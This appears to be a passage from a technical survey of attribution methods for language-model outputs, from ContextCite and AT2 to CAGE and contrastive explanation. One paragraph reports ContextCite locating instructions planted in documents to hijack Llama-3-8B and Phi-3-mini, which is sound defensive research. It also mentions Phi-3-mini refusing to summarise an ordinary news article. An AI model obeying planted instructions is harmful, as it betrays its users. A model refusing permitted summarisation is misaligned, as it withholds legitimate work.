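Monteiro Paes and colleagues also surveyed machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company and kept the responses of 88 of them. Participants read XSUM news articles with summaries by DistilBART. They saw each article highlighted in two ways, with darker colours for higher scores, and chose which version seemed to better explain how the model had produced the summary and which they preferred.

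When participants compared the scalarizers, 57% judged the BERTScore explanations higher in fidelity, 35% chose the log-probability ones, and the rest thought they were identical. More participants also preferred the BERTScore explanations, by 64% to 31%. Participants rated C-LIME above L-SHAP on both fidelity and preference, although the two methods had nearly the same AUPC.

The study measured plausibility, meaning whether the highlighted text looked to participants like a sensible source for the summary. Participants saw an article, a summary and some highlighting, none of which shows what DistilBART's output depended on. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that the participants' experience with language models improves the quality of the ratings, but even experienced participants couldn't judge that dependence from what they were shown.

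Other results from the study suggest that participants' perceptions differed from measured fidelity. On this model and dataset, C-LIME's AUPC was 13.6 and PartitionSHAP's was 9.4, a large gap, yet participants showed no significant preference between them. Participants also favoured BERTScore, while log probability gave the most robust scores across different measures in the automated tests. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that having access only to a model's text may in some cases involve no loss. That may be right for the explanations' appeal, but the study cannot establish it for their faithfulness.

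The participants had no clear preference about the level of detail either. When asked to choose between scores for whole sentences and MExGen's mixed scores, 56% chose the mixed scores, which was not a statistically significant majority.

### Later software and tests

*ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source Python toolkit that includes MExGen, along with a method that finds contrastive prompts and one that scores tokens using gradients. The toolkit works with models that users run themselves or reach through an OpenAI-compatible API, and it can plot perturbation curves for the results.

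No one seems to have published a test of MExGen on a leading model of 2026. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. A model answered a question about a Wikipedia paragraph, and MExGen found the most important sentence or words for the answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's answer to a different question about the same paragraph, once without the explanation and once with it. The test used 1,204 such pairs of questions.

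Naming the top sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 16.9 percentage points for Llama-3, 14.7 for Qwen2.5 and 9.9 for Mistral. Naming the top word or short span changed it by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. Naming both raised it by 8 to 9 points, less than naming the sentence alone. So the finer level, which accounts for most of MExGen's queries, did not help here. A word such as "six" means little to a reader who doesn't know which sentence it came from, but that doesn't explain why adding the word to its sentence reduced the gain.

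Part of the effect probably comes from the wording of the explanations. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote MExGen's top-ranked evidence as a fluent sentence, the gain shrank to about 2 points. Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate the explained ones, but explanations based on MExGen's scores did not reliably help them. A sentence that MExGen selects may also give GPT-5-mini useful information about the paragraph, whether or not the explained model relied on it.

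## How can attribution handle combined effects, multi-step answers and high cost?

Scoring the parts of a prompt separately has three weaknesses. A long document can take hundreds of queries per response, even with MExGen's reductions. Separate scores cannot show that two sentences had an effect only in combination. They also relate the response directly to the prompt, although a model may write out intermediate steps and take its answer from those. Each method below addresses one of these weaknesses.

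### Fewer runs per response

MExGen needs many queries because it deletes only a few units at a time. In each run, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes about half of a document's sentences at random and measures how probable the model's original response still is. It converts this probability $p$ into log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are easier to express as a sum of scores because they can take any value. It then fits an additive formula to the results, as LIME does, but counts every run equally. Each sentence's weight in the formula is its score. A LASSO penalty, proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes most of the weights to exactly zero.

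Because of this penalty, ContextCite can make fewer runs than the document has sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, it made 32 runs for a document of 98 sentences. Infinitely many sets of 98 weights fit 32 measurements perfectly, and the penalty favours a set with few non-zero weights. This works well only if few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this for Llama-3-8B by deleting sentences one at a time, and found that usually only a handful changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more.

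ContextCite was tested on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and gradients at finding the sentences whose removal made the response less probable. Leave-one-out would have taken about 166 runs for an average article in one of the datasets. Each run also gives the probability of every token in the response, so the same 32 runs can explain each sentence of the response separately.

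Deleting half of the text also helps with repeated facts. In a long document, C-LIME would almost never delete both copies of a sentence, but ContextCite does so in about a quarter of its runs, or eight out of 32. That should be enough to give both copies a positive score. With six copies, only one run in 64 would delete all of them, and ContextCite would probably miss the fact.

This makes very low scores hard to interpret. Given a long article about the Australian politician Robert Askin, Llama-3-8B answered a question about which party he represented. The highest score for any sentence was 0.04, compared with 34 for a sentence that contributed to a news summary. The model may have known the answer from training, or the article may have mentioned the Liberal Party so often that random deletions nearly always left a mention in place.

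ContextCite is good at finding instructions planted in a document to change the response. It ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, and in 90% and 85% of two sets of about 20 attacks each on Phi-3-mini. In one case counted as a failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire rather than the planted text. That score was probably right, because the model refused even without the planted text.

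ContextCite needs the probability that the model assigns to a fixed response, which many commercial services do not provide. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found it less accurate at predicting the effect of deleting words than of deleting sentences. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, or that words may depend on one another too strongly for an additive formula to capture.

### Learning which attention weights to use

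Running the model 32 times for every response is still a lot of computation for a service that answers thousands of questions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents a method called AT2, which avoids most of this computation by using weights that the model computes anyway. A language model takes in earlier text through many components called attention heads. For each new token, every head gives each earlier token a weight that controls how much information the head takes from it.

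Researchers had already tried averaging attention weights over all heads. In the ContextCite tests, this worked well for Llama-3-8B and badly for Phi-3-mini, and one likely reason is that heads have different functions. When Phi-3.5-mini listed the distances of a kicker's three field goals, one head put most of its weight on those three numbers in the match report, while two others put most of theirs on words with no apparent connection to the response.

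AT2 therefore learns how much to rely on each head. The score of sentence $s$ is

$$\text{score}_s = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{h,s}$$

where $a_{h,s}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the tokens of sentence $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficients $\theta_h$ are the same for every prompt. To learn them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and ran the model on each with 32 random sets of deletions. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining text correlated as closely as possible with the log-odds of the response.

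Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs, once per model. After that, explaining a response takes less than half the time of a single run. ContextCite would need 64,000 runs to explain 2,000 responses, so AT2 saves computation for someone who explains many responses from one model.

On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new formula to each response using many deletions. It did nearly as well when trained on a general collection of instructions as when trained on examples from the task itself. But AT2 needs access to the attention weights, so it can't be used on models behind a commercial API. It also uses the same coefficients for every prompt, so its scores could be misleading if a model relied on different attention heads for an unusual kind of prompt.

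### A substitute for a model that returns only text

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for services that return only text. The method trains two small networks, with about 181 million parameters in total, on prompts and the large model's responses.

The first network receives a prompt and a response as lists of sentences and returns one number, the energy $E$. Training should make the energy low when the two belong together. For a real pair $(x, y)$ and a set of wrong pairs $(x', y')$, it minimises

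$$-\log \frac{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau}}{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau} + \sum_{(x',y')} e^{-E(x',y')/\tau}}$$

This is the softmax function again, applied to pairs instead of tokens. Some of the wrong pairs combine the prompt with a response by a person or another language model, which teaches the network the large model's style. The others combine part of a prompt with part of a response to a different prompt, which teaches it which sentences go together. Both kinds are necessary, because a network trained only on the first was barely better than chance (57%) at distinguishing sentences that supported a response from sentences on the same topic that did not. A network trained on both was right 95% of the time.

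The second network learns to choose prompt sentences for a given response sentence. It is trained to choose few sentences, with low energy for the chosen ones and high energy for the rest. Once trained, it needs no further queries to the large model.

Training takes 20,000 queries. Rezaee and colleagues calculate that it saves queries overall after 20 prompts, compared with a version of LIME that makes 1,000 queries per prompt. This comparison favors the trained method. C-LIME makes ten queries per sentence, or 150 for a typical prompt of 15 sentences, and at that rate training saves queries only after about 133 prompts.

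In one test, the researchers used WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies with tables of facts. They turned each table into separate sentences, asked a model to write a biography from them, and selected the facts behind one sentence of the biography. Sufficiency measures how well the model reproduces that sentence from only the selected facts. Comprehensiveness measures how well it does so from all the other facts, so here a lower value is better. The gap between the two scores should be large.

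The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. For the first three columns of figures, another model judged whether the new biography implied the original sentence. The last two columns give the gap measured by sentence similarity and by Llama's probability for the original sentence.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Gap | Gap, similarity | Gap, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
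| LIME, text only | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| String matching | 0.602 | 0.542 | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Llama's own ranking | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | 0.408 | 0.652 | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

The energy-based method clearly beats random selection, but LIME has a larger gap on every measure. For Gemma-2-9B, the gap on the first measure was 0.228 for the energy-based method, 0.250 for LIME and 0.289 for Gemma's own ranking. String matching, which only looks for shared wording, does worse on the first measure and far better on the other two. Rezaee and colleagues treat the first measure as the most reliable and attribute the other results to word overlap. That objection is fair for the similarity measure but weaker for the probability measure, which is a direct test of how much the model's own output depends on the selected facts.

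The method is therefore attractive mainly because it needs only text and no new queries. But it learns mostly from which sentences tend to occur together, not from what happens when one is deleted, so it could link "At six" to the Friday notice even if the large model would have given the same answer without the notice. An optional stage does query the large model with shortened prompts. Each version works only for the model and kind of task it was trained on.

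### Sentences that matter only together

All the methods so far give each unit a single score. Suppose the library's notices include two sentences:

- A: "The library closes early on the day the book club meets."
- B: "The book club meets on Thursdays."

Someone asks a model which day the library closes early, and it responds "Thursday". Two sentences together give the answer, but neither does alone. Suppose the log-odds of the response are 4 (a probability of 98%) when both sentences are present and −4 (2%) otherwise.

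In the ContextCite experiments, Llama-3-70B named Steven Wilson as an artist who had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. One sentence in the context linked Wilson to King Crimson, and another gave the album's release date. ContextCite gave both sentences high scores, but separate scores cannot show whether the model needed both sentences or whether either one would have been enough.

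An extra term for the pair solves this. Let $x_A$ be +1 if sentence A is present and −1 if it is absent, and define $x_B$ in the same way. Any pattern of log-odds for the two sentences then has the form

$$f = c_0 + c_A x_A + c_B x_B + c_{AB}\, x_A x_B$$

For the book club, $c_0 = -2$ and the other three coefficients are 2. With both sentences present, the sum is $-2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 4$. Without B, it is $-2 + 2 - 2 - 2 = -4$. The table compares this case with two other ways a pair could raise the log-odds from −4 to 4.

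| How the two sentences work | Coefficient for each sentence | Coefficient for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | 2 | 2 |
| Each adds half | 2 | 0 |
| Either one suffices | 2 | −2 |

The single-sentence coefficients are the same in every row, as the Shapley values were earlier. Only the pair's coefficient shows whether the sentences complement or duplicate each other.

Combined effects are hard to measure because there are so many possible combinations. Thirty sentences form 435 pairs and more than a billion sets of all sizes, each with its own coefficient. SPEX (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on most of these coefficients being close to zero. It deletes sentences in regular patterns, so that combining the outputs of many runs gives sums of a few coefficients each. If only one coefficient in a sum is large, small shifts in the deletion patterns change its sign in a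 way that identifies the sentences it belongs to, much as an error-correcting code locates a damaged bit. SPEX then subtracts that coefficient from the other sums, which may leave some of them with only one large coefficient, and repeats the process.

SPEX can handle prompts with about a thousand units, but it needs tens of thousands of model runs per explanation. ProxySPEX, a later method from the same group, needs about a tenth as many. It runs the model on copies of the prompt with random units deleted, then trains a set of decision trees to predict the results. A tree that checks whether unit A is present and then whether unit B is present can represent their joint effect. ProxySPEX computes the coefficients from the trees without running the model again.

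ProxySPEX needs fewer runs because it assumes that when a group of sentences has a joint effect, smaller groups within it usually have effects too. The book-club sentences fit this assumption, because each has a coefficient of 2 by itself. Two instructions that each tell the model to reverse its yes-or-no answer would violate it, because either one alone changes the answer but together they cancel out, so on average each has no effect by itself. A decision tree would gain little by splitting on either instruction first, so it could easily miss the pair. SPEX does not need this assumption, but it works poorly when many small combined effects add up.

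Both methods need only a number for each edited prompt, so they can use either the model's probabilities or a text-only scalarizer. Thousands of calls to a commercial service would be expensive either way.

### Answers that depend on earlier steps

Suppose the prompt says "On Fridays the library closes two hours before its usual time of eight" and "The library is closed on public holidays". Asked about Friday, the model first writes "Two hours before eight is six" and then "The library closes at six". If we delete the Friday notice but keep the model's first sentence, the model can still copy "six" from that sentence, so attribution scores for the second sentence would understate the notice's influence.

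AT2 can score sentences the model has generated as well as those in the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on the reasoning text of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In the library example, AT2 could show that the final sentence depends on the calculation before it, but it would not show which notice the calculation came from.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow the influence all the way back with a method called CAGE. It builds a text-level attribution graph, in which each sentence of the prompt and response is a point and each link shows how much a generated sentence depends on an earlier one. (Feature-level attribution graphs instead link features inside the model.)

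CAGE takes its scores from an existing method, such as deletion or gradients, and applies it to each generated sentence in turn. If $T_{ij}$ is the score of sentence $j$ for generated sentence $i$, the strength of the link is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}$$

Negative scores become zero, and the rest are divided by their total to give shares that add up to 1. Suppose the scores for "The library closes at six" are 1.6 for the calculation, 0.2 for each of the two notices, and −0.4 for a third notice. Their shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Suppose also that the calculation's own shares are 0.9 for the Friday notice and 0.1 for the holiday notice.

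| Influence on the final sentence | Friday notice | Holiday notice |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Through the calculation | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| Total | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The direct shares make the two notices look equally important. The totals show that most of the influence comes from the Friday notice.

For longer responses, CAGE adds up every path through the graph with the matrix formula

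$$Y = A(I-A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $A$ covers direct links, $A^2$ covers paths through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The sum ends because a sentence can only depend on earlier ones. (Walker and Ewetz also give a formula for a single output, but taken literally it covers only one intermediate step.)

The totals for the prompt always add up to 1. The first generated sentence can draw only on the prompt, so its shares add up to 1, and each later sentence passes on everything it receives. Like MExGen's rescaling, the fixed total hides how much the response depends on the prompt overall.

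Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual approach, which adds up the direct scores for the prompt and discards those for generated text. They tested five scoring methods on two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, using two deletion measures and 500 examples from each of two datasets, MorehopQA and Facts. MorehopQA contains questions that take several steps to answer. In Facts, a model has to repeat some of the statements in its prompt. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average and 30% at most.

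Some of these improvements were tiny. On Facts, one area under the deletion curve fell only from 0.185 to 0.184 (lower is better). Others were substantial, such as a fall from 0.305 to 0.230 on MorehopQA when the scores came from deletion. The 40 comparisons also share prompts and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 40 independent tests.

The paper's abstract reports average gains of up to 40%, but on a different measure, using arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. This measure counts how many of the relevant sentences receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. An explanation that correctly shows one sentence mattered much more than the others can therefore score low.

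CAGE's requirements depend on the scoring method. Deletion needs the model's probabilities and about one run per sentence, including the sentences the model wrote. Gradients and attention weights need access to the model's internals. The matrix calculation adds almost no computing time.

Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that CAGE also relies on simplifying assumptions. It removes negative scores, so it leaves out any sentence that made the answer less likely. When they kept these scores and skipped the normalisation, the totals in one example grew very large and changed sign, hiding the sentences that mattered. Normalisation clearly helped when the scores came from deletion, but made little difference when they were based on attention.

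CAGE also assumes that influence passes through a sentence in fixed proportions. Suppose the model writes "The library closes at six and the café at five", drawing half from a notice about the library and half from one about the café. If it then uses that sentence to answer a question about the library, CAGE gives both notices equal credit, although only the library notice contains the answer.

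## How can an explanation show why the model chose one word rather than another?

The methods described so far score the prompt for its effect on a response, without considering what the model might have written instead. Contrastive attribution compares the target, which is the output the model produced, with a foil, which is the alternative the questioner has in mind. Each part of the prompt gets a score for how much it favoured the target over the foil. If the library model responded "At six", the target might be "six" and the foil "eight".

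### Why P rather than Q?

Philosophers studied why one thing happens rather than another long before language models existed. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), Peter Lipton defended the view that we explain an event by giving its causes. But any event has many causes, and most of them are no use to the person asking. His later essay *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A farmer may say that a drought caused it, while a World Health Organization official may say that the government had not stored enough food. Both can be right because they are answering different questions. The farmer is explaining why there was a famine that year rather than in other years, and the official is explaining why it struck India rather than other countries.

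According to Lipton's condition, to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q did not happen. Suppose Smith has paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis only if Jones never had syphilis. If both men had it, we have to look for another difference between them.

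The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a different test, in which the explanation must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. In his example, he went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979 because Monash had invited him. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass this test but would no longer explain his choice.

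Lipton admits that his condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones. When the mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls, there is only one thermometer. Likewise, when a language model writes "six" rather than "eight", there is only one prompt and one response. But the model also computes a logit for "eight", so a researcher can measure how each word of the prompt affects both candidates.

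*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben's objection that traditional theories of explanation can already deal with contrasts. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes a dispute over whether all scientific explanations are contrastive or none are, and the view that this dispute is merely about language. Contrastive attribution requires only that the two questions about the famine have different answers, which they do whichever view is right.

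### From everyday explanations to classifiers

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. His first main finding was that people ask why one event happened instead of another. He also found that they rarely expect a complete list of causes and usually settle for one or two. He believed that most AI researchers were unaware of these findings.

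Miller's example is an imaginary program that identifies spiders, beetles, bees and flies in pictures. If a user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", a good answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The number of legs would not explain "fly" instead of "beetle", because both have six. The number of eyes would, because in Miller's simplified table of features flies have five and beetles have two.

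*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to real text classifiers. In one example, the question is why a classifier labelled someone a dentist rather than an accountant, and then why a dentist rather than a surgeon. A mention of medical training could explain the first choice but not the second.

Their method uses the internal list of numbers, $h$, from which a classifier computes its logits. The last step of such a classifier typically multiplies $h$ by a separate set of weights for each class, so the difference between two logits is

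$$w_P \cdot h - w_Q \cdot h = (w_P - w_Q)\cdot h$$

Only the part of $h$ that lies along $w_P - w_Q$ affects the choice between the two classes. Jacovi and colleagues keep only that part. They then remove a feature of the input, such as a word or a concept, and measure how the probabilities of the two classes change.

### Subtracting the foil's score

Yin and Neubig brought contrastive explanation to language models by adapting three existing ways of scoring tokens. Let $z_t$ be the logit of the target and $z_f$ the logit of the foil. A model represents each prompt token $i$ as a list of numbers $e_i$, called its embedding. The gradient $\nabla_{e_i}$ of a logit measures how quickly the logit changes as each of those numbers changes. The contrastive gradient norm is

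$$\text{GN}^*_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i}(z_t - z_f)\rVert_1$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ means the sum of the absolute values. Contrastive gradient times input multiplies the same gradient by the embedding:

$$\text{GI}^*_i = \nabla_{e_i}(z_t - z_f)\cdot e_i$$

Contrastive erasure replaces the token's embedding with zeros, giving the edited prompt $x_{\neg i}$, and runs the model again:

$$\text{E}^*_i = \bigl[z_t(x) - z_t(x_{\neg i})\bigr] - \bigl[z_f(x) - z_f(x_{\neg i})\bigr]$$

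The plain versions are the same formulas without the foil.

For erasure, the contrastive score is visibly the target's plain score minus the foil's. The same is true of gradient times input, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients:

$$\nabla_{e_i}(z_t - z_f)\cdot e_i = \nabla_{e_i} z_t\cdot e_i - \nabla_{e_i} z_f\cdot e_i$$

With the gradient norm, subtracting the foil's score from the target's doesn't give the contrastive score. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, and the gradients for the target and foil are $(2, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$. Each has an L1 norm of 3, so subtracting the scores gives 0, but the difference between the gradients is $(3, -3)$, which has an L1 norm of 6. Swapping the target and foil would also give 6, so the contrastive gradient norm doesn't show which of the two words a token favours.

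The choice between logits and log probabilities makes no difference to a contrast. At a temperature of 1, the log probability of the target is its logit minus a normaliser that is the same for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\log p_t = z_t - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Subtracting the same expression for the foil cancels the normaliser and leaves

$$\log p_t - \log p_f = z_t - z_f$$

In Nguyen's experiment, logits and log probabilities gave noticeably different rankings of the prompt tokens. This disagreement disappears when we subtract the foil's logit or log probability from the target's, but it would remain if we subtracted the probabilities themselves.

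### "Barking" rather than "crying"

Take GPT-2's continuation of "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The logits below are invented, and deletion stands in for erasure.

| Prompt | "barking" | "crying" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Without "from" | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Without "dog" | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Deleting "from" lowers "barking" by 6, and deleting "dog" lowers it by 3, so "from" has the higher plain score. But deleting "from" also lowers "crying" by 5.5, while deleting "dog" leaves "crying" unchanged. The contrastive scores are therefore $6 - 5.5 = 0.5$ for "from" and $3 - 0 = 3$ for "dog".

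After the complete prompt, "barking" is about 20 times ($e^3$) as likely as "crying". Without "from", it is still about 12 times as likely, although both words become much less likely. Without "dog", the two are equally likely.

Lipton describes a car that belches black smoke. Many causes of the smoke also make the car run normally, and removing one of them might only stop the engine. The driver needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. In the dog example, "from" is a similar shared cause, because it makes any verb ending in "-ing" more likely.

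Negative contrastive scores show which input words favored the alternative. Suppose the prompt is "Can you stop the dog and the baby from", and that "dog" raises only the score of "barking", by 3, while "baby" raises only the score of "crying", also by 3. The contrastive scores for "barking" over "crying" are then 3 for "dog" and −3 for "baby". A display of only the positive scores would credit "dog" with the choice and omit the equally strong effect of "baby" in the other direction.

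Contrastive erasure is a form of leave-one-out, with $z_t - z_f$ as the scalarizer, so it has the same trouble with duplicates.

### Agreement with grammar

Yin and Neubig tested their scores on sentences in which grammar determines the choice of a word. They used BLiMP, a dataset of sentence pairs that differ by one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They wrote rules to find the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, here "Katherine", and checked how highly each method ranked that word when explaining why GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) or GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) would choose the grammatical word over the other.

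One of the paper's measures is the mean reciprocal rank. A sentence counts as 1 if the deciding word has the highest score, ½ if it comes second, ⅓ if it comes third, and so on. The table averages the paper's figures for 11 sets of sentences.

| Method | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
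| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Random scores do quite well because the prompts are short. The contrastive version of every method does better on average than the non-contrastive one, and Yin and Neubig conclude that contrastive explanations agree better with the grammatical evidence. However, on GPT-Neo, contrastive gradient times input did no better than random scores, and the non-contrastive version beat it on eight of the 11 sets.

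The plain scores did best when the deciding word came right before the target. In "Phillip was lifting this mouse", the word "this" rules out "mice". On GPT-2, plain gradient times input scored 0.98 on sentences of this kind, against 0.51 for the contrastive version. But in these sentences the deciding word is also the last word of the prompt, where plain scores tend to peak anyway. When an adjective came in between, as in "this upset child", the plain version fell to 0.35, below the contrastive version's 0.45. Yin and Neubig found that in most cases the advantage of contrastive scores grew with the distance between the deciding word and the target.

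The test uses rules of English grammar to identify the word that should determine the model's choice, so it measures how well the scores agree with a linguist's expectations rather than whether they are faithful to the model. If GPT-2 chose "herself" for some other reason, perhaps because of the verb, a faithful explanation would get a low mark.

### Can people predict the model better?

Yin and Neubig also tested whether explanations help people predict the model. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two words, such as "black" and "green", and said which of the two GPT-2 had predicted. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, giving 4,000 judgements in total. GPT-2 was right in half the examples, so knowing the correct word was not enough to predict its choice.

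| Explanation shown | Accuracy | Accuracy when GPT-2 was right | Accuracy when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient times input, plain | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, plain | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

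Adding the foil improved accuracy by about 1.6 points for gradient times input (13 more correct answers) and 1.5 points for erasure (12 more), with about 800 judgements per row. In Yin and Neubig's statistical analysis, which allows for differences between participants and word pairs, the effect is 1.5 points (p = 0.050), at the conventional limit for significance.

It is also unclear which predictions improved. The table shows gains mainly on examples where GPT-2 was wrong, but the statistical analysis shows a significant gain only where GPT-2 was right. Under every condition, the students predicted GPT-2's mistakes at about chance level, which suggests that they mostly chose the word that seemed right to them.

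Adding the foil made erasure explanations much more convincing but only slightly more informative. The share that students called useful rose by 18 points, while accuracy rose by 1.5 points.

### Following the preference through the prompt

Gradients can misjudge how a model responds to larger changes in its input. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, therefore follow the probabilities themselves as the prompt grows, a method they call token distribution dynamics. A model needs a prediction only after the last token of the prompt, but the same calculation works after every earlier token. One run can therefore give the probabilities of the target and foil after one token, two tokens, and so on. If $p_i$ stands for the probabilities after the first $i$ tokens, the preference at that point is

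$$r_i = p_i(\text{target}) - p_i(\text{foil})$$

and the score of token $i$ is $r_i - r_{i-1}$, the change when the model reads it. (The first token simply gets $r_1$.) This is the forward version. The backward version starts with only the last token and adds the earlier ones one at a time, which takes one run per token. A third version adds the two scores.

These scores are like Shapley values computed from a single ordering of the prompt's parts. The forward version uses the order in which the model reads the prompt, and the backward version uses the reverse. If a prompt repeats a fact, the forward version credits the first statement and the backward version credits the last.

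The method subtracts probabilities rather than logits, so the normaliser doesn't cancel. Suppose that after "Can you stop the dog", "barking" has a probability of 0.02 and "crying" 0.001. Adding "from" raises these to 0.40 and 0.02. "Barking" is still 20 times as likely as "crying", but the difference between their probabilities rises from 0.019 to 0.38, so the forward version attributes nearly all of the final difference to "from". Feng and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness and recommend the backward version when computing time allows.

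They compared the methods on 11 of the BLiMP sets. They replaced every token in the prompt with spaces, restored the tokens in order of their scores, and measured the target's share of the combined probability of target and foil. A higher average share is better because it means the top-ranked tokens were enough to restore the model's preference for the target. In the table, integrated gradients is an established method that does not use a foil.

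| Method | GPT-2 | GPT-J | BLOOM | Pythia | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 63.7 | 64.0 | 62.8 | 63.3 | 60.0 |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 59.7 |
| Backward version, no foil | 67.5 | 67.9 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 63.8 |
| Backward version, with foil | 70.5 | 70.6 | 70.2 | 71.3 | 63.7 |

All the models except GPT-2 have 6 to 7 billion parameters. The foil improved the backward version by 3 to 4 points on four models and made no difference on Llama 2. Explanations that use the foil should have an advantage, since the test measures a preference between target and foil. But contrastive gradient times input was at most 2.4 points better than integrated gradients, and slightly worse on Llama 2. On this evidence, how the scores are computed matters at least as much as the foil.

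Token distribution dynamics also works with sets of words. Feng and colleagues treated a list of offensive words as targets and all other words as foils. They scored the tokens in 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke offensive text and replaced the top 15% with spaces. The average toxicity of GPT-2's continuations, as rated by an automatic classifier, fell from 0.49 to 0.20. Choosing the tokens with the two contrastive gradient methods instead lowered it to 0.24 and 0.26. This is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with grammar, because changing the chosen tokens changed what the model wrote. It doesn't show that using foils contributed to the drop, since the experiment had no version without them.

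### When the foil makes little difference

In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) questioned whether contrastive explanations differ much from plain ones, and whether they are closer to how people explain. They trained RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, each in three sizes, to classify texts, then ranked the words of each text by plain and by contrastive scores. The table gives the range of correlations between the two rankings.

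| Task | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five medical occupations | 0.88–0.93 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.38–0.62 |
| Eight classes of animal | 0.97–0.99 | 0.70–0.86 | 0.54–0.79 |

When RoBERTa only had to choose between positive and negative sentiment, the correlation was above 0.99. Eberle and colleagues suggest that with two classes, a plain explanation already compares the predicted class with the only alternative. For gradients of the log probability, this is exactly true. Differentiating the formula for $\log p_t$ gives

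$$\nabla \log p_t = \sum_j p_j\,\nabla(z_t - z_j)$$

which is the average of the contrasts with every possible output, weighted by probability. With two classes, only one contrast is left in the sum, so the plain and contrastive rankings are identical. A language model averages over tens of thousands of tokens, and a single foil can give a very different ranking from that average.

This may be why T5 had the lowest correlations. RoBERTa and GPT-2 had a classification layer with one output per class, whereas T5 wrote the class as text, choosing from its whole vocabulary. Eberle and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations are particularly useful for generative models.

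They also asked people to mark the words in 100 short biographies that showed why someone was, for example, a surgeon, or a surgeon rather than a physician. When the question named an alternative occupation, people marked four words on average instead of eight. In one surgeon's biography, they no longer marked "medical degree", which would fit a physician equally well. But people who answered different questions agreed with one another about as much as people who answered the same one. The models' contrastive scores were also no closer to people's choices than the non-contrastive scores.

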